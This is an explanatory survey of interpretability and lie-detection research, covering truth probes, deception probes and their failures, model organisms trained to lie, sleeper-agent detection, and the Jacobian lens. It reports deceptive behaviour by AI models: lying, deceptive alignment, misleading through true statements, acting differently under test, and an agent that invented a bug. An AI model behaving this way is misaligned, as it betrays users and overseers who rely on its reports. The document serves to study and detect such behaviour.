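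For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a given small error in about $1/n$ of the time sampling takes, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomials, but the experiments used ordinary ReLU neurons. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

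The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers used the algorithm to estimate how often an output would pass a high threshold, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, guessing a probability of zero is better than sampling for anything rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

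Theory contributed a lot here. An analysis of the errors showed that the obvious version of the algorithm would fail because some cumulants don't shrink as the network gets wider, and it led to two corrections. When the researchers removed them, widening the network no longer reduced the error. But the basic method dates from 2022, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), its researchers found these details only because they had made beating sampling their goal. Even the most theoretical programme in the field made faster progress once it had something to measure, as pragmatic researchers advise for everyone else.

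### Training, unproved conjectures and unreadable explanations

Random networks don't do anything useful, and the method doesn't yet work on trained ones. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. The Center compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. If these updates took as long as the training, they would double its cost, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

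If the step worked, developers could train a model to lower the estimated chance of a disaster that never came up in training. They might also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well on every training input but would pursue other aims elsewhere. But they would still need a formal description of the inputs, which exists for random numbers or board games but not for what people type into a chatbot. They would also need a detector that a clever model couldn't fool.

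Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that the center's methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest began with random networks of eight hidden layers. Frontier language models are trained and much deeper.

The programme also rests on unproven conjectures. Wu and colleagues call the general one "bold". It would imply, for instance, that you could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without running any games. The argument for it is the intuition that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly, which is reasonable but a weak basis for a safety guarantee.

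The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to $1/N$, so its running total grows without limit, as the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ does. The Center had made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite and so do strictly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true for several problems but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which does not refute the original principle, because that principle only requires matching sampling.

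The counterexample also shows an advantage of putting the definitions first. An AI system can try to prove or disprove a precise conjecture, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a feature is "meaningful". This is why the Center encourages people to use language models in its contest. If AI systems keep getting better at mathematics, work of this kind could go much faster.

The Alignment Research Center accepts another objection, that nobody would be able to read the explanations. It expects them to be up to about as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible, and it wants an algorithm to read them instead. Its approach therefore doesn't depend on people being able to understand most of what a network does, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope they can. The Center describes the approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". However,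 the explanations can answer only questions that someone can state mathematically. An engineer who wanted to know why a model had lied would get a probability, which would still be very useful to someone deciding whether to release the model.

### A physics of learning, and an account of computation

Other researchers want a theory of networks first. In 2025 and 2026 a number of them argued that deep learning can have a scientific theory, much as physics explains a gas without following every particle. The part of this work closest to interpretability is singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. It studies how many different settings of the weights do almost equally well. If the loss near the best setting of a single weight $w$ is $w^2$, the settings with a loss below 0.0001 cover a range of 0.02. If the loss is $w^4$, they cover a range of 0.2, ten times as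 wide. A number called the learning coefficient measures this difference, and the theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low coefficient when they fit the data about equally well. Researchers have estimated the coefficient during the training of small transformers and used it to divide the training into stages. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, the coefficient can be estimated without knowing the finished mechanism. However, the theory strictly describes an idealised Bayesian learner, not the training method people use, and the coefficient can show that a network has changed without showing what it now computes.

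CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field lacks a clear enough idea of what a computation in a network is. The essay began as an attempt to reconcile circuits with gradient descent, the training process that adjusts the weights. The author had thought of circuits as competing for survival during training, somewhat like organisms, and expected to define them exactly later. But the predictions turned out to depend heavily on that definition, and the obvious candidates didn't seem consistent. The author now thinks that what looked like implementation details are the real problem, and proposes working backwards by looking for parts of the network that training keeps or discards together. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid explanations for one XOR network, which suggests that the difficulty is real, but the author describes the proposed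 answer as incomplete. Researchers have also learned true things without settling what a circuit is, for example by finding circuits that predicted a model's mistakes.

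## Looking for beliefs and lies without an agreed definition of either

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network. Lie detectors are harder to test because researchers first have to sort a set of replies into lies and non-lies, which requires some idea of what a language model believes.

Suppose you ask a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The model may represent Canberra as the right answer, or it may represent Sydney, which many people believe is the capital. Its output also depends on the prompt, which might tell it to give wrong answers or to play a character who is bad at geography.

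| The model represents as true | It outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Honest and correct |
| Canberra | Sydney | A lie |
| Sydney | Sydney | An honest mistake |
| Sydney | Canberra | Depends on the definition |

If you only compare outputs with facts, a lie and an honest mistake look the same. Researchers hope to tell them apart by reading activations, but they don't fully agree on what a lie is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) says a model lies when it contradicts the belief of its usual assistant character, which would include the case in the last row. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a definition that also requires the statement to be false, which would exclude that case.

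### Truth probes, with and without labels

Researchers train a truth probe on a model's activations at the end of statements labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on six subjects.

The labels record what is true. This matches what the model represents as true only if the model knows the answer, so researchers have to use well-known facts. But they would most like to use the probe on questions that nobody can label.

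Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and ran the model on it twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Then they trained the probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, while minimising

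$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each test question. This barely affected most models, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%, as you would hope if it was detecting something other than the model's upcoming output.

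### Bananas, sheds and negations

The method relied on few properties besides truth being consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can also give zero loss. For example, a probe could set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always 1.

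This proof shows that useless probes can get a perfect score, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes then identified the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

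The result with Alice is more worrying, because a model has to track what characters think in order to predict text about them. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so we can't use consistency to determine whose beliefs a probe has found.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found failures in both kinds of probe. When they rebuilt the unlabelled method with simple sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In most cases the probe had learned which sentence contained the negation, even though the subtraction was supposed to prevent this.

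Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probe looked much better at first, with 69–88% accuracy on most subjects left out of its training. But on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was only 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to its training data raised this to only 53–60%.

The probe may have learned something like "true and contains no negation". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that nearly coincide with truth on easy facts, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. Researchers can rule out some of these with better data, but to rule out all of them they would need sentences that are true but disputed, which they can't label reliably.

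### Deception probes and false alarms

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception instead of falsehood. They paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and trained the probe to distinguish the resulting activations. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold for flagging a reply. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

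That detector would still be useful if lies were common. But suppose one reply in a thousand is deceptive and a company checks 100,000 replies. The probe would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 93% of its alarms would be false.

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on lies that a prompt told the model to tell, and on lies it had learned in training. For the learned lies they built 13 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. One treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

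| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Learned lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | How the model answers 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Another AI model as judge | The reply and the model's written reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

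Part of the drop for the Goldowsky-Dill probe comes from its threshold. The probe still scored a lie higher than an honest reply about 75% of the time, but the threshold that worked on ordinary text no longer separated the two. The judge's score overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the written reasoning, which is what the judge reads.

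When prompts told 31 open models to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models. Nobody has shown that this also holds for lies that models have learned to tell.

The probes also respond to things other than lying. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, half of them written while the models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. The failures were worst when true and false answers followed the same description of the character, so the probes couldn't use the description to tell them apart.

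To find out why, they built three tests in which truth and some other property favored different answers. In one, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that tracks obedience to instructions would prefer "[11]", the wrong answer. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests. A new probe, which they trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, though they had also designed the tests.

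Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss deception that uses only true statements. For example, a person who broke a vase could mislead someone by truthfully saying that the cat was in the room. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can also reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### Four conditions for a belief

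After these early failures, Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) set out four conditions that an internal state should meet to be called a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true on subjects the model ought to know about. We attribute beliefs to a model to help explain why it does well, and false beliefs would rarely explain its success. The labelled probes passed this test on their original data, but the trouble with negations shows why passing it isn't enough.

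*Coherence* means that a model's beliefs should fit together. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The method should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Burns and colleagues relied on a simple form of coherence, which Alice's opinions also satisfy.

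*Uniformity* means that the same method should read beliefs about cities, numbers and job candidates. This condition is partly for our convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but then we couldn't test a probe on known facts and trust it on unknown ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. This is only weak evidence against uniformity, because better methods might find a common pattern that simple probes miss.

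*Use* requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. In their earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them to invest. To test for use, a researcher could push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and check whether the model starts recommending a newspaper to keep off the rain.

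Use is the hardest condition to test in a model that lies, because a model that aims to deceive also does better if its beliefs are true. Researchers need to know something about what the model is trying to achieve to predict what the intervention should do. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model meets all four conditions. If none does, they think talking about models' beliefs would probably not be very useful.

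### Stick insects, actors and changed minds

Researchers usually label lies with a much simpler rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses replies from the public dataset Liars' Bench and counts a reply as a lie if someone had instructed the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule assumes a belief the model showed in one conversation carries over to another. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left open how stable a model's beliefs should be.

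Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that getting such labels is the main obstacle to progress. They care most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. They identify three problems with finding clear examples.

Some deception involves no thought about what others believe. A stick insect fools birds without trying to, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining works. A poker player who bluffs, however, is thinking about what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, and a detector that catches it may not catch a model that deceives the way the poker player does. To tell which kind they have, researchers need to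 vary what the model has reason to think about the other person and see whether its behaviour changes.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent working for the White House who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene that included stage directions about its posture. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to write prompts from this benchmark, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The model may have been playing a part, as an actor does on stage, without deceiving anyone.

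Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity. But with the benchmark's fictional characters, a single request to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about what it was, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems and find none sufficient. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception, but they would still have to establish what the model knows. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but a detector tested on those labels might recognise only deception that the model spells out. If they trained a belief into a model, they would have to check whether the model actually held it. In real-world examples, the model's actions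 give better evidence of its goals, but its behaviour also has more possible explanations. A detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody could currently show that it did.

Their concerns apply to published data. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check one part of Liars' Bench, and its judgements differed from 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest replies. They also surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One family was AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours built by Sheshadri and colleagues. Most of its models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and the original Llama claimed to have four of the hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to have them.

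### What a definition would have changed

The best argument for putting definitions first is that the choice of definition can change whether a statement counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther says the earth is flat, because the user sees the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Cooney and colleagues note that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case it isn't lying. A detector that didn't flag the statement would therefore fail the first team's test but could be right by the second team's definition.

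Clearer concepts might also have saved some work. Burns and colleagues supposed that few features besides truth would be consistent across negations. This was a conceptual claim, and Farquhar and colleagues refuted it with a few lines of algebra.

But most of the failures had little to do with definitions. Philosophers had defined lying long before anyone trained a probe, and no definition would have shown that a probe was tracking negations or square brackets. Researchers found that out by running the probe on new sentences. They could also agree on what "lie" means and still not know whether Gemini believed it was Qwen.

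Others would set aside belief and test only whether a detector predicts bad behaviour. Anthropic did this with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. It built probes from very general pairs of examples, in which a model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one example and no in the other. The probes used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet they predicted, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model would misbehave.

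Cooney and colleagues call the modest version of this approach the "weak hope". A detector can help an auditor even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, and a moderate score is enough if the auditor has other evidence. The "strong hope" is that detectors can support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a dangerous goal". Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are nowhere near supporting such claims, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

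Predicting behaviour works well as a standard when researchers can see the behaviour. With the sleeper agents, they could check every prediction because they had planted the behaviour themselves. A model that deceived its developers strategically might give them nothing to check until it was too late, and it might also behave differently once it recognised a test. Cooney and colleagues point out that testing for lies is also circular, because researchers can't prove that a test model is lying unless they already have some way to detect the lie. The test therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

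The two approaches are closer than they look if one accepts the account of belief that Smith and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps us predict what it does. We do this easily with animals, because we can guess what they want and work out what they believe from their actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only action is producing text.

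Williams and colleagues hold the third position, that concepts and experiments should develop together, and the work on belief is one of their main examples. Levinstein and Herrmann's criticisms led Marks and Tegmark to build new datasets and to intervene on the directions they had found to test whether models used them. Herrmann and Levinstein then drew on those experiments for their four conditions.

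Their other example is introspection, where early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. A model could give accurate reports by knowing about language models in general. After the philosopher Robert Long pointed this out, he and several interpretability researchers tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

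This position fits the history best. Researchers had to choose a definition before they could label anything, but a provisional one was enough, and they learned from failed experiments where it needed work. Williams and colleagues have a weaker case that the field needs philosophers in particular. Farquhar and colleagues, who like Smith, Chughtai and Nanda work at Google DeepMind, made much the same argument about consistency as Levinstein and Herrmann.

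Philosophers may have more to add on how to respond when a detector flags something. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. A detector might flag all three, but a developer should remove only the first.

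## Reading a model's unspoken concepts without tracing every circuit

A truth probe can find only the property that someone trained it to find. With two newer methods, researchers try to list the concepts a model represents at a given moment without choosing them beforehand. For example, a model might have to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". If researchers can read "spider" off its activations before it outputs "8", they seem to have explained part of the answer without tracing any attention heads.

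Whether this counts as a mechanistic explanation depends on whose standard you use. It meets Barez and colleagues' standard if researchers also intervene, for example by replacing "spider" with another animal. It falls short of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "no gaps" condition, because finding "spider" doesn't explain how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find the algorithm that computes them; listing concepts is a method of the first kind.

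### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output of a calculation per tiny change in each input. Here the input is the residual stream at a middle layer, and the output is the residual stream at the final layer, which the model converts into a score for every token. The slopes therefore show which small changes at the middle layer would make the model more likely to output a given token, such as "France", either immediately or later in the text.

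On a single prompt, some of these slopes reflect only the context. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, in which a stronger representation of "enemy" makes "France" more likely. Suppose a model's residual stream had just two numbers, and these were the slopes for "France" in three texts:

| Text | Slope for the first number | Slope for the second number |
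|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 2 | 3 |
| Cookery column | 2 | −1 |
| Travel guide | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The first number promotes "France" in every text, while the second does so only when the enemy is French. Averaging the slopes keeps the first effect and cancels the second, so the direction for "France" is (2, 0). An activation of (3, 5) scores 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6. It would have scored 21 with the slopes from the first text alone.

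Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average covers all prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, researchers score it against all these directions and look at the tokens with the highest scores.

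The older logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, which works badly early in the network. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from a middle layer, and it tends to give the final answer without showing the intermediate concepts. For a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, it gave "red" at depths where the J-lens still gave "colour" or "Mars".

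### Swapping France for China

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the main finding with a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The answer is the euro, and "France" should show up inside the model even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. If someone replaces that internal "France" with "China", the model should answer "yuan".

The published trials don't include that exact question, but two come close. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the same France-to-China swap changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, though those prompts named France. The spider question doesn't name the concept, and replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. To make such a swap, researchers measure how much of each concept's direction an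 activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in two larger models. It was less reliable when Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one concept could be used to answer many different questions, working in 76 of 192 cases at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not match the lens's directions.

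Swapping the middle step, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against a less interesting explanation for the successes, that the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8" and the swap changes the answer directly. If that were true, both swaps should work at the same depth. The evidence is convincing according to the review, though in a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

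Gurnee and colleagues also found the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the change from affecting the J-lens part at later layers. The answer seems to depend mostly on a small share of what the model represents about "spider".

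### The workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results with global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in people. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work largely in isolation, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace all of them can use. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who developed a neuronal version of the theory, trace the starting idea to Bernard Baars in 1988. Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about how information moves through the model and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

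The theory guided the team's search before they had any findings. People can usually put consciously accessible thoughts into words, so the team looked for representations that the model could put into words. The theory also gave the team ideas for other tests.

A workspace should be small. At a typical position in the text, about 25 J-lens directions were active above chance, accounting for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. A workspace should also be widely connected. The next block of neurons amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

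Routine work should not depend on the concepts the J-lens reads. When the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment.

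This last claim is hard to test fairly, because nobody has an independent list of a language model's routine tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need these directions, but that would make the prediction true by definition. They also acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a given task will need the directions.

The theory's most specific prediction is "ignition", a sudden commitment to one interpretation of an ambiguous input. To test it, the team fed Claude blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between the two. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is better evidence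 than the others that something changes at that depth.

After the first results, Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with the team in May and June 2026, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions. They call the finding a landmark because it gives their hypothesis a mechanistic, testable version. The analogy has limits, since a transformer has no obvious separate processors and no loops within a single pass through its layers.

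The workspace account also led to a new experiment. If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone paused it during a task. They gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without any pause. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, a similar removal reversed only part of the improvement.

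The review treats this as weak evidence for the paper's main claims, because other theories could have motivated the same experiment. It also offers an explanation of the J-lens that needs no theory of consciousness. A model that answers two-step questions has to store the first result somewhere, and if many circuits use that result, it's efficient for them to use the same direction. On this view, the workspace theory helped the team choose good experiments, but the swaps would be just as informative if the theory were wrong about brains.

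### Corrections from the R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of a network. Either the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails there. *R-Lens* (2026) suggests the lens is at fault, since it works backwards from the last layer and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens changes the backward calculation. For example, it treats the factor that rescales the residual stream as a constant, and when a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, it splits the credit evenly between them.

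The R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below a thousand other tokens. Removing the R-lens directions for the middle step usually hurt the model's accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions, which suggests that the R-lens directions are closer to what the model uses. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size, and the smallest models showed none.

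So the early layers looked empty at least partly because of a flaw in the J-lens. This weakens one argument for a workspace that begins a third of the way through the model, although "Japan" could be present at layer 2 without being available to many other parts of the model. The experiment with blended country names still supports a change about a third of the way through Claude.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October to deal with a different source of noise. The J-lens gives every position in the source texts equal weight, but some positions contribute very noisy slopes. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor results. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. The result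 is still one matrix per layer, and it recovered known middle steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The method also requires researchers to make more choices, such as which tokens count as spurious.

None of these corrections explains the result of *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2 in which the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as few as ten prompts had been enough to beat the older lenses. One of the tests ranked the model's final answer, which the J-lens isn't designed to predict, but the J-lens also did worse on the task where the author expected it to do better. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large models and don't know how the workspace depends on model size.

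### Training a model to describe activations

The J-lens produces a list of single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in sentences.

One way to train a verbalizer is to reward it for correctly answering questions about the other model, such as what text that model is processing or what its hidden instructions are. Researchers need to know the right answers to grade the verbalizer, so they can't train it directly on the thoughts they most want to discover. Astral Codex Ten notes that the verbalizer may miss kinds of misbehaviour unlike those in its training.

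Natural language autoencoders mostly avoid the need for known answers. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The two train together to reduce

$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2,$$

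where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. The objective resembles a sparse autoencoder's, with a paragraph in place of the dictionary items. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the early descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions far off, and both improve during training.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "a rainy afternoon" for every activation from a legal contract, the reconstructor could learn to associate that phrase with contracts, and the score wouldn't drop. In practice the descriptions seem plausible, which makes any false details harder to notice. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a verbalizer may learn to include ungrounded information because the reconstructor can adapt to it.

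They tried to reduce this risk with a related method, the oracle lens. They trained its reconstructor first, then kept it fixed while the describing model learned. They suspect that its phrases contain less invented content than the descriptions from natural language autoencoders. But on one measure, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, considerably less than those autoencoders achieve.

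Reconstruction accuracy therefore can't show whether a description is right. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with a natural language autoencoder by giving an AI investigator six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had represented, each scored out of ten. The investigator did about as well with either tool on four transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 with the J-lens, and 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoder.

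But the answer key came from the earlier work with natural language autoencoders. In one transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replies in Russian. According to the key, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing Russian at those positions, and the investigator lost marks for saying so. The J-lens may have missed a real representation, or the autoencoder may have described one that wasn't there, and this test can't distinguish the two.

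The describing model is also a black box. Astral Codex Ten points out that it can't explain how it knows what it knows, and that language models tend to guess when they are unsure. If it is a copy of the model under investigation, it may share any bad intentions that model has. Researchers can still check its claims without understanding how it works. They could edit a description, turn it back into an activation with the reconstructor, and see whether the original model's behaviour changes as the edit implies.

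### Concepts compared with circuits

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to build a rough circuit for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which they describe as the "verbalizable skeleton" of the computation. The values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order, along with "doubled". Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" made the model answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the directions the lens can label. Most of the influence on the answer came from unlabeled parts of the activations.

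| | J-lens | Natural language autoencoder | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The new answer when one concept replaces another | The original activation, given only the description | The effect of removing or changing particular parts |
| What it leaves out | How the model computes each concept, and concepts without a one-token name | How the activation arose, and which parts of it later layers use | Other routes to the same answer, and behaviours nobody has traced |
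| How it can be wrong | It can list noise, or a concept the model isn't using for the task | It can include invented details | It can pass one ablation test and fail another, or be one of many circuits that fit |

As with a probe, a concept can show up without the model using it for the task. "Spanish" appeared just as often when Claude was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language, but swapping it affected only the naming task.

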